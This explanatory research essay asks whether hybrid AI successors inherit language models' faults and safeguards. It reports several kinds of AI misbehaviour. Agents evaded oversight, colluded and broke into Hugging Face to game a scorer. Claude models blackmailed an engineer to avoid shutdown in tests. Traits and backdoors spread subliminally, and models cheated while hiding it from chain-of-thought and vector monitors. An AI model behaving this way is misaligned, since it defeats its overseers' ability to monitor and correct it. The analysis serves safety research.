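Language models can also pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to those traits. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. In the usual experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They filter out any output that contains anything else and train a "student" model on thousands of the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student says "cat" much more often than it did before training.

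Cloud's team found that this worked when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when they came from different ones, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen. A simplified version of the mathematics explains why. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small amount *d*. Its outputs on any set of inputs then change by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* records how strongly each output responds to each weight. When the student takes a small training step towards those outputs, its weights change by a multiple of *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The dot product of this step with *d* is a multiple of |*Jd*|², which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, even if the inputs are only numbers. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, so moving towards the same outputs won't necessarily move it towards the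 same traits.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed that a tendency to cheat can spread in the same way as a harmless trait like a love of cats. They altered a Qwen model's internal activity so that it tried to cheat in nearly every game against a chess engine, in a test where cheating is the only way to win. They then trained a copy of the original model on 100,000 lists of numbers generated by the altered model. This copy cheated, or tried to, in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Control models trained on numbers from the original model, or from randomly altered copies of it, did so in at most 7.3% of games.

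A teacher model also passed on a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. The teacher answered in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained only on numbers the teacher generated did the same for 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name, and never for prompts with a man's name. An ordinary safety test would probably miss a trait like this unless it included the trigger.

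In the chess experiment and the main backdoor experiment, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its most likely next tokens, which carry more information than the tokens it wrote. Companies use this method for distillation. The backdoor also passed through the written tokens alone when the team used 50 times as much data.

Other researchers found the effect much more fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen students on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. One set of students mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the test began with the same standard instruction as the training examples ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud…"), but in 12.9% without it, not far above the original model's 8.9%. The effect also disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead of using LoRA.

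Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found subliminal learning after training all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M. LoRA is therefore not necessary, though the effect may well be weaker or harder to produce without it. This matters for successors because a company building a major new system is likely to train all its weights.

### Does the hidden route need a shared base model?

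Later experiments suggest that a shared base model makes hidden transfer much stronger but is not required. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that three animal preferences did not transfer between the Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a small transfer from Qwen to Llama after training on a million lists of numbers.

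Tang and colleagues tested the condition most systematically, using small models that differed in their starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. They counted a run as a success if the student ended up with a stronger preference for the animal than every control student had.

| Experiment | Same base model | Different base model |
|---|---|---|
| Dubiński and colleagues, letter counting | Accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8% | 9.5%, against 9.3% for the control |
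| *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, love of cats | 57–80% of answers | A few percent of answers |
| Tang and colleagues, Pythia, share of runs that succeeded | 97% | 19% |
| Same, median gain in those runs | 35.3 points | 0.8 points |

The median in the last row is low, but a few effects were large, including one of 61 points. Many of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models came after so much training that the students had become worse at language in general, which a developer would notice.

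Tang and colleagues also tested on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and in a comparison of small models, sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage. The results with numbers were different, but here the trait is not really hidden, because the teacher's probabilities include that of the word "bear" at every position. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, the team removed animal names from the calculation. Almost nothing then passed from Pythia-160M to a larger Pythia model, while some transfer between identical models remained.

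Ordinary prose seems to fall in between. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* describes other work in which traits passed between model families through natural-language text, even after the text was filtered. Prose can hint at a preference in many more ways than numbers can, and a filter for the word "cat" will miss some of them.

A successor with fresh weights would therefore avoid most of the faults that a language model can pass on through unrelated data, but not those that are visible in the data. If some of a language model's solutions to programming exercises trick the tests, a student trained on them can learn the trick whatever weights it started with. Developers can at least search for such examples. They can also limit the transfer of faults through unrelated data by taking training text from a different model family than the one that supplied the weights.

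Some hybrids already come fairly close to the risky condition. SIMA 2 began as a smaller Gemini model, and a larger one wrote some of the reasoning it learned from. Models of different sizes cannot start from exactly the same weights, so the experiments suggest a weaker effect than between copies of one model. Nobody has published a measurement for this pair.

### Language models as designers

Evidence is weakest for the possibility that a language model could pass on faults by designing its successor. Testing this properly would require having a language model design a new kind of AI and then tracing faults in the result back to the designer. There seems to be no such published experiment.

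*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives some idea of how errors could get through. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the three investigators had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 records of what the agents had done. Many of the records ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, a model that had also powered some of the agents.

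The model made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, which may have made the agents look better than they deserved. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them but could not rule out that it had. They thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of its mistakes, but no one could have read that much in six days.

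Researchers who use language models to test a new design will face the same pressure, and an overlooked mistake in a safety test could reach the successor even if no human or machine intended it. This is only an analogy, and the investigation does not show how often such mistakes would matter or whether later checks would catch them.

### Three causes of faults

The experiments suggest sorting a hybrid's faults by cause. Some faults come from an earlier model's weights or data. RL can produce some regardless of the starting point, and others appear only when builders combine parts that work acceptably on their own.

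| Cause | Examples | Would fresh weights remove the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | A reward model's preference for "freedom", a tendency to cheat learned from a teacher's numbers | Often, but not if the data shows it openly or a grader rewards it |
| RL | Boats that circle for points, programs that trick their tests | No |
| Combination | A planner that exploits errors in its world model, a robot that has lost its language model's refusals | Only if the fault depends on the old weights |

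Search gives a simple example of a fault that comes from combining components. A language model might produce a harmful plan 2% of the time, and a scoring program might have a rare flaw that makes it overrate that plan. Neither causes much trouble alone. But if the system generates 100 plans and keeps the highest-scoring one, there is about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) that at least one is harmful, and the scoring flaw will then lead the system to select it.

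The same behaviour can have different causes. The agents in OpenAI's boat-racing game had never read about cheating and found their trick by trial and error. A language model's training text describes tests and how people have tricked them, so RL with a faulty reward may lead the model to a cheat sooner. The model could also have learned to cheat from another model's data, like the chess players.

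Marblestone's argument that human text gives a model roughly normal values still counts in favour of inheritance here. A builder who removes the language model to escape its faults also loses those values as a starting point, and does nothing to correct the reward. Transformer points out that an agent chasing the wrong goal is a much more serious problem when it manages a hospital or a power grid.

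Researchers can separate the first two causes by keeping the reward and swapping the starting model. A fault that disappears was probably inherited, and a fault that remains probably came from the reward. Christian and colleagues did something similar when they kept the preference data and changed the base model.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in of July 2026 shows how hard it is to find the cause of a fault outside a controlled experiment. It happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

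Many of the agents had an impossible task. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets cannot be broken into by the permitted method. The agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined it because it might help the whole group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

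LeCun blames the people who set up the test. He told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. The second claim has good support. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly, and the company added no new security measures.

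Bad design explains why the attack succeeded, but not why the agents attempted it. They had been instructed to use only the permitted method and told that any other would fail. They may instead have been doing what their training had rewarded, which would make the break-in a far more capable version of the boats' circling.

Some details suggest that the behaviour came from RL. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May, and one researcher told the investigators that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases. But the investigators had agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training. Before the investigators published their findings, METR, the evaluation organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, had called for future inquiries to cover this. The Decoder also asks whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular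 RL runs.

Inheritance must have played some part, since the agents' knowledge of software and how scorers work came at least partly from human text. Their willingness to help one another could have come from the same source or from the training in collaboration. The setting also mattered, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some with enough budget to run for days, and together they achieved things that the investigators think none could have managed alone.

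A proper test would give the same tasks to the main model before and after its RL training, and then to a different language model with the same RL training. Outsiders cannot run this test because the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, is internal to OpenAI. METR (2026) also quotes OpenAI as saying that it has since deactivated and encrypted the model. The records cannot replace the test because they do not show how often each model stayed within the rules. OpenAI selected them by searching for agents that had used the message board or shown signs of the intrusion.

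LeCun's explanation also counts against the replacement view. If leaky sandboxes were the whole problem, a new architecture would not have prevented the behaviour, because a sandbox leaks just as badly around a system with a world model. If RL caused the behaviour, his advice to prefer planning over RL might help, but Silver's plan to learn everything from experience would not. Leaving out the language model would be the right fix only if the behaviour came mainly from pretraining, and the investigation offers little evidence of that.

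## Whether safety training and readable reasoning carry over

A hybrid could inherit a language model's faults with or without its safeguards, because the two depend on different features of the model.

### Values learned from human text

The main reason to want hybrid systems to inherit from language models is Marblestone's argument that learning from human writing gives a model roughly normal values. He told the publication Transformer that such a model starts "fairly close to something you can tweak" into an honest and helpful assistant, whereas a system that learns only from reward does not.

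He thinks an AI modelled more closely on the brain might be "pretty dangerous". In an interview with Patel, he said the brain's secret lies in its reward functions rather than its architecture. If he is right, an AI that copied the brain's way of learning without its rewards would be able to learn but might lack much of what makes people care about one another.

One objection is that a model can imitate the values in text without holding them. A pretrained model writes a kind reply because a person would probably have written one, which doesn't require any concern for the reader. This doesn't affect the model's behaviour while it only imitates, but it could once reinforcement learning rewards something other than imitation. Raters can reward only the help they notice, so training for helpfulness may produce a system that tries to look helpful.

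In the RL formula, *β* sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose a pretrained model behaves honestly 90% of the time and cheating earns 1 more point of reward than honesty. Honesty falls to 55% if *β* is 0.5 and to 6% if *β* is 0.2. A good starting point therefore helps most when later training is light or rewards the same behaviour. The formula doesn't depend on whether the model cares about honesty, although a system that did care might be harder to train into cheating in practice.

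### Robots that follow dangerous instructions

Developers also train language models to refuse harmful requests. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are a good test of whether this training carries over, since they contain a language model but control a robot.

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes 51 dangerous tasks for robot arms, such as pushing a fork into a power strip. The dangerous tasks are paired with safe ones in the same scene that need similar movements. In one pair, the safe task is to put a power bank on a tray, and the dangerous task is to put it on a stove. This distinguishes caution from clumsiness, because a robot that can do the safe task should be physically able to do the dangerous one.

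The team trained four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations of safe tasks, without any dangerous instructions, and tested them in simulation on ten pairs. It counted completed tasks and cases where the robot reached the last moment before harm, such as by bringing the fork to the socket. A robot that then drops the fork has failed at the task, but it has not refused. The table gives averages over the ten pairs.

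| VLA | Safe tasks completed | Dangerous tasks completed | Dangerous tasks at least nearly completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7% | 6% | 13% |
| VLA-Adapter | 25% | 22% | 44% |
| NORA | 28% | 23% | 50% |
| π0 | 36% | 33% | 61% |

The robots completed almost as many dangerous tasks as safe ones, and the more skilful robots did more harm. Each VLA also became better at both kinds of task together during training. The clearest exception was putting an egg in a microwave, which π0 did 7% of the time, compared with 18% for the safe version of the task. That could be caution, or an egg could be harder to handle.

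Chen and colleagues also tested π0 on a real arm, using harmless stand-ins for the dangerous objects and people. It completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. In 82 of 100 trials, it handed a stand-in for a dangerous object to a soft mannequin representing a baby.

### Lost refusals or refusals that never applied

Robot training might have erased the models' refusals, or the models might never have learned to refuse through movement. Chen and colleagues point out that this training teaches a policy to copy movements but includes no signal about whether an instruction is acceptable. They suspect that the policies have some relevant knowledge but don't use it when choosing actions.

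Their evidence comes from Qwen3-VL-32B, a vision-language model (VLM) used as a separate safety judge. It recognised every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but missed all the cases of throwing away valuables. Because it is much larger than the models inside the robots, its knowledge is weak evidence of what they know. The team also did not measure how often those smaller models refused unsafe requests before robot training, so it is unclear whether they refused any to begin with.

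Other work shows that both explanations are plausible. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that even harmless further training can weaken a language model's refusals, and that a few harmful examples can do disproportionate damage.

*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows that refusals can also fail even when training hasn't removed them. Before extra safety training, a VLM refused 78.0% of harmful requests when it had to answer a question about a picture, but only 9.7% when it had to point to part of the picture. The weights were the same in both tasks, so its refusals must have depended heavily on the kind of output. Extra safety training raised refusals in the pointing task to 96.5%. A robot's movement is even less like a written answer than pointing is, so a VLA might fail to refuse even if robot training left its language model's refusals intact.

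Developers can teach a robot arm to refuse a dangerous task by moving away. Chen and colleagues added demonstrations in which the arm approaches the dangerous area and then returns to a resting position. π0's completion of dangerous tasks fell from 33% to 4% in simulation, with no loss on safe tasks, and from 39.6% to 0.4% on the real arm. The remaining failures in simulation mostly involved tasks whose safe and dangerous versions looked or sounded alike, so the policy may have learned the appearance of particular hazards rather than a general idea of danger.

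*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that refusal training is the wrong method for actions. Harmful text is harmful in itself, but the harm in an action can depend on whether the user authorised it, and a model can't learn to check a permission that never appears in its input. This is a good argument about an office agent that deletes files. It applies less well to putting a fork in a socket, where the danger is visible, and the HazardArena results suggest that training helps a lot in such cases.

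In their survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) note that a VLA inherits its language model's vulnerability to malicious instructions. Physical action also makes safeguards harder to apply. No filter can undo a movement that has already caused an injury, small errors build up over a long task, and a safety check can arrive too late. In HazardArena, the 32-billion-weight judge took about three seconds per decision, so the team consulted it only occasionally during a task.

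### How far alignment training reaches

Alignment training can fail to carry over to new settings even within a language model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The tests let the models use software tools, but nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of conversations without tools.

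The team concluded that the models reverted to what they had learned in pretraining. A model seemed to treat the test as the start of a dramatic story and behave as an AI might in fiction. It behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. This complicates Marblestone's argument, because human writing may express normal values on average while its stories about AI in a crisis are often much darker.

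Kutasov and colleagues then compared several remedies using Claude Sonnet 4, which chose the unethical option in 22% of tests. After training on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations very similar to the tests, it still chose the unethical option 15% of the time. Examples in which the AI also explained its values reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

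The most efficient training data was a set of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. These conversations looked quite different from the tests, but they worked as well as a set of test-like examples 28 times larger. The resulting model also did better than the others on a broader check for misbehaviour.

Training on documents can also help. In another experiment, training on texts about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the improvements lasted through later RL. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment training can end up with different values if they are first trained on different documents about how they should behave. A builder who copies a model's weights therefore also copies the effects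 of those documents, which can't be seen from the alignment data alone.

Like the least effective of Kutasov's methods, the refusal demonstrations in HazardArena show the right behaviour without giving reasons. Teaching a robot why some actions are dangerous might generalise better, but the evidence for this comes from text models.

A hybrid may also go through far more RL than these models did. In a separate 2026 project, Anthropic used AI agents to look for ways to correct alignment failures, but did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive RL on other tasks. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on situations like the tests improved the test results but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. If a model's developer has this much trouble extending its good behaviour to new situations, a robot maker who retrains the model for a different purpose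 should expect more trouble.

### Reasoning that people can read

Today's most capable language models usually solve hard problems by writing out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A person or another AI can read this text and check it for signs of trouble. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) reports that models about to cheat have written things as plain as "Let's hack".

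This works partly because of the transformer architecture. Information in a transformer passes upwards through a fixed number of layers, and the only way back to the bottom is through a token the model has written. A model with 60 layers can therefore perform at most about 60 sequential steps of computation before it writes a token. It has to use its own text as a notepad for longer chains of reasoning.

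The architecture explains why models write out their reasoning, but not why people can understand it. A model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues think this is unlikely by default, because pretraining on human text teaches models to use words roughly as people do. Readable reasoning therefore depends on both the architecture and the pretraining data, and a successor could change either.

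OpenAI found that a monitor given a model's chain of thought does far better than one given only its actions and final answers, and that longer reasoning makes monitoring easier. But a model can reason about simple things without writing them down, so a harmless-looking chain of thought doesn't prove that the model is safe.

Korbak and 40 colleagues, from most of the leading AI companies and from outside institutes, warned that this advantage could disappear. RL that rewards only correct answers might let the writing drift away from normal English. Training a model to make its reasoning look good might teach it to hide its intentions. New architectures might remove the need to write at all. OpenAI has since committed to not training directly on the reasoning of its frontier models. Korbak, Carroll and Baker announced that the company would also report how well its models can control what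 their reasoning reveals.

### Repairing damaged reasoning

Ordinary efforts to save compute can also make reasoning less informative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained an open OpenAI model with 120 billion weights to reason more briefly. On difficult science questions, its score for complete and understandable reasoning fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4.

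They then tried to reverse the damage by rewarding reasoning that is informative about the output. For a prompt *x*, reasoning *z* and output *o*, the basic reward is

(log *p*(*o* | *x*, *z*) − log average *p*(*o* | *x*, *z*′)) / length of *o*

The average covers all the reasoning *z*′ that the model produced for the same prompt. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning but 0.2 on average. The difference in log probability is log 4, or about 1.39, before dividing by length. If the reasoning is so vague that it fits any output equally well, the reward is zero. The team also penalised the model for changing which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning, to discourage it from inventing a code.

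The repair recovered 56% of the lost score on the science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. In another experiment, a smaller model had learned to cheat on programming tests without revealing it in its reasoning. The repair raised the share of cheats that a monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%, but most still went undetected.

### Reasoning in internal vectors

Some new models do part of their reasoning without words. They feed their internal activity back into themselves as the next input, in the form of a long list of numbers called a vector, instead of writing a token. This is faster but leaves no text to read. Researchers can still train a small classifier, called a probe, to look for signs of a particular behaviour in the vectors.

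*Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) showed that such a model can reason towards a harmful choice and then give a harmless answer. Ramjee trained a small model to do this in stories about moral choices. It gave the moral answer 91.7% of the time, almost as often as when its hidden reasoning was harmless. A probe on the first vector could distinguish harmful from harmless reasoning with 89% accuracy, but by the sixth vector accuracy had fallen to 58%, not far above chance. A monitor would therefore need to check the early vectors. The experiment doesn't show that hidden harmful reasoning would arise without such training.

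*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested whether a monitor could tell when a hint, such as a user's guess at the answer, had changed a small model's answer. In mathematics, readable reasoning often exposed the hint's influence. When a model relied on the hint, its answer contradicted its last calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% of the time when it did not. On questions about everyday situations, the written reasoning helped much less, since a model can find a plausible justification for almost any answer.

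A probe that read the model's internal activity as it gave its answer was usually the best monitor, whether or not the model reasoned in words. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and access to the model's internals mattered more for monitoring than the form of reasoning.

The results on an unfamiliar set of everyday questions are less reassuring. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.76 for the model with readable reasoning, and 0.74 and 0.53 for the two models that reasoned in vectors. Its scores for those two models also dropped more from their levels on familiar questions. These drops matter because a successor will often face unfamiliar situations.

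*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) is more optimistic, reporting that researchers can identify and change the meanings of such vectors in models with up to 8 billion weights. Even so, researchers have to train a probe on examples of the behaviour it should detect, so it is hard to build one that detects kinds of misbehaviour nobody expected, which a person reading text can notice.

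Two policy documents therefore favour keeping reasoning in words. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that, other things being equal, developers prefer architectures that need written reasoning until interpretability tools are about as informative. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) says that a safety argument based on monitoring written reasoning works only if the most advanced AIs continue to resemble language models, or if another model can translate their reasoning into text.

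That condition may not hold for long. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) says that companies are beginning to explore architectures that could reason at length in a form people can't read. It proposes that they report each design's opaque serial depth, which is roughly the longest chain of computation a model can perform without writing anything readable. The 60-layer transformer has a depth of about 60. If a similar model fed its vectors back 100 times before writing, its depth would be about 6,000.

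Existing hybrids differ in how much of their planning people can read. π0.5 writes its next small task in words before moving, so a person can read what it plans to do but not how it will move. The V-JEPA 2 planner compares possible futures entirely in vectors. People might be able to learn such a planner's goal and predicted outcomes in some other way, but methods for reading chains of thought would not work on it.

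### Which research methods would transfer

Later training cannot erase researchers' methods for studying language models, because those methods are not stored in a model's weights. How well they would work on a very different system depends on whether their assumptions hold for it.

Tests of outward behaviour assume the least about how a system works. A tester can give any capable system an opportunity to deceive someone or acquire a dangerous ability, then watch what it does. Much of the software that runs and records such tests would also transfer. But the tests themselves may need adapting. A planner that accepts only pictures as goals cannot process a written dilemma, and HazardArena needed its matched tasks because a robot can appear careful when it is only clumsy.

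The results might also mean something different, because a question that reliably exposes flattery in language models could fail to predict it in a system that generalises differently. Even for language models, Anthropic describes automated audits as only proxies for real-world misalignment.

Interpretability tools may transfer in part. One common method breaks a network's activity into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers then infer what each component does from the situations that activate it. This method doesn't depend on language. Any general system will need only a little of its knowledge for a particular task, and a few active components are easier to follow than thousands. There is less reason to expect methods for steering a model by adjusting its internal activity to carry over.

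If different systems learn similar representations, researchers might be able to translate a successor's internal activity into a language model's concepts and then into English. The Platonic representation hypothesis predicts this similarity, but the representations of text and image models have so far been only modestly similar.

Researchers could repeat today's training experiments on a hybrid. In one kind, researchers secretly give a model a bad goal and ask other researchers to find it. In another, they let a model cheat during training and check whether it becomes worse in other ways. Both require only a system that researchers can train to do specific things. But the old findings might not hold, and an artificially created fault might resemble a natural one even less than it does in a language model. Researchers would mostly lose the methods that examine written reasoning.

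There might not be enough time to repeat this work if Byrnes is right that a new kind of AI could become superintelligent after a few person-years of research.

### What decides whether the safeguards survive

A hybrid can keep a language model's faults and lose its safeguards. The HazardArena robots are close to an example, although it is unclear how much safety training their language models originally had.

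Later training tends to preserve faults more than safeguards. A fault can survive simply because the reward doesn't discourage it, as happened with the preferences that reward models inherit. Safeguards are often at a disadvantage, because refusing a request earns no reward if the reward is for completing tasks, and writing out long reasoning takes time and computing power. Builders also have good reason to protect the knowledge that makes a pretrained model useful, but a robot's performance score may not change if it stops refusing requests.

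Hybrids will not inevitably lose their safeguards, since Kutasov's improvements survived RL and robots can learn to refuse. Much depends on whether the language model still acts through text, the form in which it learned them. The outcome also depends on whether later training includes cases where refusing is right, and whether long reasoning still has to be expressed in words. Builders partly control all of these factors. Measuring refusals before and after each stage of training would show where they disappear. Some hybrids, such as AlphaProof, need few refusals because a wrong step in a proof can do little harm.

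Keeping the language model as a separate component that reads and writes text will probably preserve more of its safeguards than retraining it to move a robot. But those safeguards protect people only if the rest of the system stops when the language model refuses.

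## How much safety can be designed into a hybrid

LeCun offers a planner with guardrail objectives as an alternative to fine-tuning. He calls this objective-driven AI. The design goes back to his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and his slides from April 2026 still show it.

### The objective-driven design

LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a talk at MIT, sets out the parts. Written as a formula, the planner looks for the actions *a*₀, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ₋₁ that minimise

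*C*(*s*ₙ) + *λ* · [*G*(*s*₁) + *G*(*s*₂) + … + *G*(*s*ₙ)]

where *s*₀ = *E*(*o*) and *s*ₜ₊₁ = *P*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

The encoder *E* turns the sensors' observation *o* into an abstract state *s*₀. The world model *P* predicts each later state from the previous state and the action taken. The task cost *C* measures how far the final state is from the goal. The guardrail cost *G* is high for dangerous states and applies to every state along the way. The weight *λ* sets how much danger counts relative to success. LeCun's slides allow for several guardrail costs and call them "immutable", meaning that further learning can't change them.

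Suppose a robot has to bring someone a coffee. It encodes the view from its cameras, imagines many sequences of movements and predicts where each would lead. The short route from the kitchen takes 20 seconds but passes close to a toddler, so its total guardrail cost is 15. The long route takes 40 seconds and has no guardrail cost. If the task cost is the time in seconds and *λ* is 1, the short route costs 35 and the long one 40, so the robot carries hot coffee past the toddler. If *λ* is 2, the short route costs 50, so the robot takes the long one. It makes the first movement of the chosen plan, then looks and plans again.

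A builder can forbid dangerous states outright or penalize them, but someone still has to choose the risk threshold or the weight of the penalty. Carrying hot coffee always involves some risk, so a robot that tolerated none could never do it.

This design has an advantage over fine-tuning because the guardrail applies to every plan the system considers, including plans for situations nobody thought of during training. Engineers can also inspect or replace the guardrail without retraining the world model.

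The advantage holds only while the system is planning, and planning is slow. LeCun therefore also suggests training a fast policy to copy the planner's choices, much as a person learns to drive without thinking about each movement. The policy can either give the planner a first guess or act by itself. In the second case, no guardrail checks the result, and safety depends on how well the policy learned from examples, which is the weakness LeCun sees in fine-tuned language models.

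### Where a language model could come in

In the dialogue design in LeCun's slides, a planner searches for a list of numbers that represents a good answer, and a language model turns the numbers into words. According to the slides, minimising the cost functions "gives guarantees" and makes it unnecessary to train the system on human ratings. However, the guardrails check the planned representation rather than the finished text, so they will miss any false detail the language model adds unless the system also checks the written answer.

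A language model could also turn instructions into costs. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a module called the configurator, which sets up the other modules, including the cost, for each task. If the user says "get me a coffee, I'm late", the system has to work out how much the hurry should count. If a language model does this and gets it wrong, the task cost is distorted, but a fixed guardrail still limits the damage.

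The risk is greater if a language model supplies the guardrail by judging whether a predicted outcome is harmful. *SafePred* (2026) describes such a guardrail for agents that operate a computer, in which a language model predicts the short- and long-term consequences of an action. It made the agents safer in tests, but according to the paper's analysis of failures, this kind of guardrail is limited by the quality of the model's reasoning and of the written safety policy. One version used a model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on the predictions of a larger commercial model, so even the guardrail can inherit traits from another model by distillation.

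Relying more on predictions does not always help. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) compared different ways of using them and found that restricting an agent's actions based on predictions was sometimes useful protection, but the benefit varied between models and environments. These restrictions also required much more computing and could reduce the number of tasks the agent completed.

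Finally, a language model could propose plans, and the planner could use the world model and guardrails to choose among them. The language model would not directly control the robot, but it would determine which plans the planner could choose from.

### Byrnes's objection

Someone still has to write down what counts as dangerous. Byrnes (2023) argued in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that nobody knows how to do this for a very capable planner, even one without a language model.

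Byrnes criticised the part of the 2022 paper called the intrinsic cost, a fixed module that measures the system's "discomfort". The paper suggests that it could include equivalents of pain, hunger and curiosity, along with social drives such as pleasure in human company and praise. Byrnes thinks the equivalents of pain, hunger and curiosity would work against human control. A robot that minimises hunger, measured by its battery level, has a reason to prevent anyone from stopping it recharging. Almost any goal gives a capable planner reasons to stay switched on and gain resources, which Byrnes illustrates with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". Removing hunger and pain from the list therefore wouldn't solve the problem.

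The social drives are supposed to counteract this, but the paper describes them in only a few phrases. Byrnes therefore guessed how someone might build them. People would watch video from the robot's cameras and rate whether those nearby seem happy, are in pain or are praising the robot. A network would learn to predict the ratings, and the builders would then freeze the network and use it as part of the cost function. A planner could then get an excellent score by strapping people into beds and giving them heroin, since they would seem happy and keep thanking the robot.

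Byrnes's more technical point is that the planner, because it searches for low scores, tends to find inputs that two learned networks wrongly score low. The frozen network has to score situations unlike any in its training data, and the critic, a second network that estimates future costs, has to score plans unlike any the system has tried. In one of his examples, a robot that enjoys watching happy people discovers that it enjoys a video with certain strange textures even more.

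One reader replied that the cost module would receive the world model's abstract states, not raw video. Byrnes thought this might reduce the first problem but would make rating harder, because people can't easily tell what an abstract state represents. The meaning of the states would also change as the world model learned, while the cost module stayed fixed. Another reader suggested training separate networks to translate the states into text, and slowing the world model's learning so that the cost module and human understanding could keep up. That could work, but the system would lose much of the quick adaptation that LeCun considers the essence of intelligence.

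In slides from two months later, LeCun gives a general answer that doesn't mention Byrnes. He would solve alignment by "trial and error", testing systems in sandboxes, and he compares designing objectives to making laws. This approach is reasonable for a coffee robot, whose mistakes are visible and mostly minor, but less reassuring for a planner that can predict what its testers want to see. The slides also list two relevant problems as unsolved: how to learn cost functions from observed behaviour, and how to prevent bad plans where the world model is inaccurate.

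Byrnes's objection is strong for broad goals, such as keeping people well, that nobody can reduce to a few measurements, but it is weaker for narrow rules. A rule that limits the force of a robot's arm needs no learned idea of human welfare, and a planner can't fool a force sensor with a strange video. However, most of the harm that a general-purpose system could do can't be reduced to a few measurements.

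### Why search makes small errors matter

How much protection a guardrail gives depends on how the system chooses its plans, even if the guardrail catches 99% of harmful ones. Suppose a planner considers many plans, and 1,000 harmful ones would do better on the task than any safe one. If the guardrail misses 1% of them, about 10 get through, and the chance that it catches all 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000. The planner then picks one of the harmful plans that got through, because they pass as safe and do better on the task than any plan that really is safe.

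If the guardrail missed only one harmful plan in 10,000, the chance that at least one got through would fall to about 10%. But a more powerful planner might find 100,000 harmful plans instead of 1,000, and about 10 would get through again, so the guardrail has to improve as the search does.

The calculation assumes that the guardrail's errors are independent. In practice, the guardrail tends to catch or miss similar plans together, so it might catch all 1,000 or miss a whole group of them. The assumption that harmful plans do best is also not always true. The best way to fetch a coffee is usually harmless, but the easiest way to raise a company's reported profits might well be fraud.

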